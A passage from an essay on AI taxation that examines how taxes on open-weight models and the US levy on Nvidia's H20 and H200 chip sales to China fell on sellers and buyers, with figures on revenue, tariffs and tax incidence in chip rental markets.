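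Open-weight models are harder to tax because the developer may sell nothing. Under Casar's bill, the company that deploys such a model pays the tax, and only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A hospital that downloaded a DeepSeek model to help its existing staff would owe no tax, but it would presumably pay more for Claude if Anthropic passed on its own tax. This difference would help Chinese developers, as Luckey fears, and also Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines when customers run their models themselves.

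### The levy on Nvidia's sales to China

The closest real case to an added tax is a US government charge on some AI chips. In August 2025, President Trump offered to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a slower chip made for that market, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, he announced a similar arrangement for the better H200 at 25%.

The 15% charge seems to have raised almost nothing. Later that August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation to require it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 sales under the new licences in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026. Even if Nvidia paid the full 15%, the government received only about $9 million.

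Large orders for the H20 had never arrived. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China and didn't mention the 15%.

For the H200, the government turned the charge into an import tariff. The licences required the chips to pass through the United States for inspection, and Nvidia owed 25% when they arrived. By May 2026, the United States had cleared more than ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing had not approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). In July, an American official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

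The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Each buyer had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October, before stopping these sales. Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced this on 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter.

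If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it came to about $600 million for that quarter. Sales in the previous quarter were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, so they would have added at most $220 million. No official total seems to be public, and the actual total may be lower if customs officers valued the chips at less than their final price.

### Did the levy change what buyers did?

The tariff itself gave Chinese customers no reason to buy fewer chips, because they didn't pay it. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) said it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to them. Nvidia could afford to absorb the tariff because its gross margin across all products was 75%. On average, a chip that sold for $100 cost the company about $25, which left about $50 after a $25 tariff.

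The tariff probably didn't end the sales either, since Nvidia had just sold $2.4 billion of chips while paying it. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Beijing had been refusing most deliveries, that Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left the week before the halt, and that Washington had issued new rules the day before it. The rules bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies expected them to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue in a year, far more than the tariff did.

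Even without those events, the case would be weak evidence about an ordinary tax. Nvidia was banned from selling these chips to China before the deal, and the levy was the price of an exemption. Sales therefore rose when the levy began, whereas a new tax on a legal product would normally reduce them. Both governments also limited how many chips could cross the border, and a price has little effect under such limits. The levy also didn't apply to Blackwell chips, and Unemployment Labs found traces of those in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's newest models.

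The levy shows that the seller may pay the tax. Nvidia had H200s it was struggling to sell, and the Chinese government wanted Nvidia's customers there to buy from Huawei. American developers have less bargaining power because they compete with each other for scarce chips.

A chip shortage can nevertheless protect developers that rent. Suppose chips rent for $11 an hour, and some would stand idle at any higher price. If the government adds a 10% tax, owners have to cut their price to $10 before tax so that customers still pay $11. The supply of chips is nearly fixed for a year or two, so owners would bear most of the tax at first. After that, lower returns would lead them to order fewer chips, and rents would rise.

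A developer that buys its chips has less protection from the tax. Nvidia's customers are already waiting for deliveries, which suggests many would pay more than the list price, so Nvidia would have little reason to lower it to offset the tax. An entrant that bought a cluster would probably pay most of the tax immediately, while one that rented would pay most of its share later.
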